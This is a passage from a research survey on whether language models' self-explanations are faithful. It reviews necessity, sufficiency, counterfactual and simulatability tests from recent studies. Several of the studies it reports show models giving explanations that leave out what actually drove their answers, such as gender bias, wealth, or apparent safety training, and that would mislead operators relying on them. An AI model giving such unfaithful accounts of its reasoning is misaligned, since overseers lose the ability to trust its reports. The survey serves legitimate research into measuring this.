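| Responses in which an uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses in which an uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations are positive, so the stated order carries some information, but for individual models they range from 0.014 to 0.755. Ranking the cited factors by necessity also gave a different order than ranking them by sufficiency, so the disagreement seen with "not" and "wonderful" also occurs in current models. On the advisor task, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

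The figures of 57.6 and 58.1% partly reflect how the comparison works. On the advisor task, it compares the highest-scoring of 15 uncited factors with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones, and with three runs a factor can easily score well by luck. If all 18 factors mattered equally and every run were a coin toss, the best uncited factor would still beat the worst cited one at least 86% of the time. Real runs at the study's settings are surely less random than that, so luck probably explains only part of the result. On the task where the factors are risky passages, the prompts contain at most four of them, so usually no more than one is uncited, which helps explain the lower rates on that task.

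A fairer comparison uses equal numbers of cited and uncited factors. On the advisor task, the three cited factors had an average necessity of 0.584 and an average sufficiency of 0.264, compared with 0.561 and 0.261 for the three highest-scoring uncited factors. Some uncited factors therefore mattered about as much as those the models named, which a reader of the explanation wouldn't expect. This doesn't show that the models chose badly, because the comparison still favors the uncited factors, which were picked after scoring.

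On the prompt task, the models cited jailbreak attempts, when present, more often than any other category, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the risk score. An operator who relied on the explanations would therefore be misled about what drove the ratings.

GPT-5.4 chose which factors to cite better with more reasoning. Without reasoning, 76% of advisor responses and 25% of prompt responses left a factor of higher sufficiency uncited. At the highest reasoning setting, these shares fell to 40% and 3%. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily.

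The scores also depend on the size of the change. In a comparison on two Claude models, Pawar and colleagues found that the first-named factor in the prompt task had a necessity of 0.706 when they replaced the risky passage with one from a contrasting category, but 0.311 when they only reworded it. Neither number is the true necessity because they measure the effects of different changes, much as we would expect from Nguyen and colleagues' theorem.

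Another weakness of the sufficiency test on client profiles is that it replaces 17 of the 18 facts with a marker meaning "unknown." Pawar and colleagues avoid that marker in their main necessity test because missing information may itself affect the recommendation.

Even with the fixed list, about 24% of the three positions in the explanations changed when Pawar and colleagues asked again about the same input. When models could name factors in their own words, 86 to 93% changed, though many of those changes were only paraphrases. The fixed list makes testing easier, but results obtained with it don't directly cover the free explanations that people usually read.

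### Sufficient for the correct answer

Some recent work defines "sufficiency" in a way that has little to do with how a model reached its answer. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) define it as the probability that a separate model assigns to the correct answer when given the explanation. They collected explanations from seven language models for 2,590 school science questions. The separate model, Qwen3 1.7B, received the question, the answer options and the explanation. To limit leakage, they masked the option letters and any exact copies of an option's text.

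Average sufficiency in English was between 81.8 and 87.3%, compared with 80.7% when Qwen3 was given no explanation. Most of the score therefore reflects Qwen3's ability to answer from the question alone. The masking leaves paraphrases of the answer in place, so some of the gain from adding explanations may be leakage.

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak then asked the models for shorter explanations. Sufficiency fell as the explanations shrank, but often slowly. In English, accuracy with explanations from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini stayed above 84% even when the explanations were cut by 90%. Shorter explanations can therefore cost less and still support the right answer.

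On a Persian translation of the questions, sufficiency with explanations from two of the seven models was below the baseline of 72.8%. However, that baseline is hard to reconcile with Qwen3's accuracy. Qwen3 chose the correct option for only 47.85% of the Persian questions, so its average probability for the correct option could not exceed about 74%. An average of 72.8% would require near certainty whenever it was right and a near tie whenever it was wrong, which suggests an error in one of the figures.

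Even if measured perfectly, this kind of sufficiency would not be evidence of faithfulness, because the explanation is used to predict the correct answer rather than the model's answer.

### Changing the input and checking the explanation

A sufficiency test checks whether the reasons given in an explanation are enough to support the answer. It cannot detect a cause that the explanation leaves out if the stated reasons also support the answer. Counterfactual tests change part of the input, check whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the explanation.

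Atanasova and colleagues paired their reconstruction test with a simple test of this kind. They inserted words into the input until the model's label changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of them. In one example, adding "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" changed the label from neutral to contradiction, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person," didn't mention the color. They found such failures for 31 to 37% of e-SNLI inputs, 43 to 52% of ComVE inputs and 49 to 59% of CoS-E inputs, depending on the model.

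These rates are much higher than the reconstruction test's rates on e-SNLI, but they measure something else. They are for explanations of edited inputs, and inserting a random word can make a sentence odd. The new word may also have shifted the model's attention to another part of the input, so an explanation that discusses that part could be correct. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not test it.

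In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts instead of single words. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. They then swapped only the genders. GPT-3.5 chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

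A sufficiency test would probably have missed this. One explanation said that only the younger candidate's description mentioned problem-solving skills, so a reader could easily tell from it which candidate the model had chosen. But when the candidates' genders changed, the model no longer chose the candidate with those skills.

To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write versions in which one concept is changed or missing. For each concept they calculate

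causal effect = average KL divergence between the model's answers to the edited questions and its answers to the original

implied effect = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence

Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation, across concepts, between how much a concept affects the model's answers and how often the explanations mention it. They collect 50 responses to each question, so their measurements include variation between runs. They then use a statistical model to pool information across questions, which makes the estimates more stable.

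In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and GPT-4o has to say which is "generally incompetent." It nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had a causal effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o frequently picked the man asking for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity can't fully explain the original answer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity.

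On 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the samples are small and the intervals wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on social bias). The omissions are more informative than the scores. Although GPT-3.5 scored highest on social bias, its explanations left out the influence of bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out the apparent influence of safety training.

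### Predicting answers to related questions

The most favorable recent evidence comes from tests of counterfactual simulatability, which measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a different question. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets about subjects such as heart disease and employee turnover. The two cases in a pair typically differed in one or two features. Five language models served as observers. They saw the first case, the explained model's answer and the second case, and predicted the second answer with and without the explanation. The score is

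normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86%, for example, they remove 30% of the errors, and the normalized gain is 30%.

This design handles leakage differently from LAS. The observer knows the first answer in both conditions, so an explanation that merely restates it adds nothing. Unlike an explanation-only classifier, the observer has to apply the explanation to a second case, so the explanation helps only if it contains something that carries over.

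Explanations helped for all 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with normalized gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average gain by subject ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

About 5 to 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was sufficient for the first answer, so an explanation-only classifier could have predicted that answer from it. Only the second dilemma shows that the principle doesn't account for the model's choices. Each model answered each case only once, so chance could explain a single example like this, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same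 dilemma.

The researchers ran two models many times to check how much random variation could matter. An ideal observer who always predicted the most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore limits the gain, but most of the shortfall has other causes.

The researchers used a swap test to check whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model that wrote them. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

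| Model family | Gain with own explanations (%) | Gain with another model's explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |

Models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, and the researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. That counts against the view in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models have no access to the processes behind their answers. But another model's explanation gave 88 to 95% of the same benefit, and that model could not have been describing the first one's decision process. Most of the benefit to observers therefore comes from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer. The remaining advantage bears most directly on faithfulness.

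The size of the gain also depends on who is predicting. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked language models to predict answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and asked people to predict only GPT-4's. Explanations helped both people and language models. They raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger one gained less mainly because it predicted better without explanations. Step-by-step reasoning helped no more than an explanation written after the answer. Hong and Roth present the gains as evidence that explanations are useful, and leave open whether they are faithful.

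Models can also propose a counterfactual by stating what change to the input would have changed their answer. Researchers can then make that change and check whether the answer changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models can easily suggest changes that work, but these tend to be so large that they reveal little. When models try to keep the change minimal, it often fails to alter the answer. The models did not spontaneously try to predict their own responses, and prompting them to do so didn't help significantly.

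*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more positive results for larger models, whose proposed edits changed their own answers more often. When models were prompted to use rationales to guide their edits, the edits became smaller and closer to what people would highlight but changed the answer less often, so the explanations were more plausible but less faithful.

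These studies don't agree on whether larger models explain themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found steady improvement with size in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among proprietary models, and Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak relation. The results may be compatible, because the tests measure different things. A model could get better at naming a factor that influenced its answer without writing explanations complete enough to determine that answer.

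Counterfactual tests have their own loophole, because an explanation can mention everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which covers 75 models from 13 families, examines how such tests treat long explanations and how far developers could game them. An explanation that repeated the entire input would always pass Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test, just as the whole input would score very well as a rationale under ERASER. Matton and colleagues' score doesn't reward this, because if a model mentions every concept every time, its mentions don't vary and so can't correlate with the causal effects. Simulatability should also resist it, because a list of everything in the first case doesn't tell an observer which difference will matter in the second.
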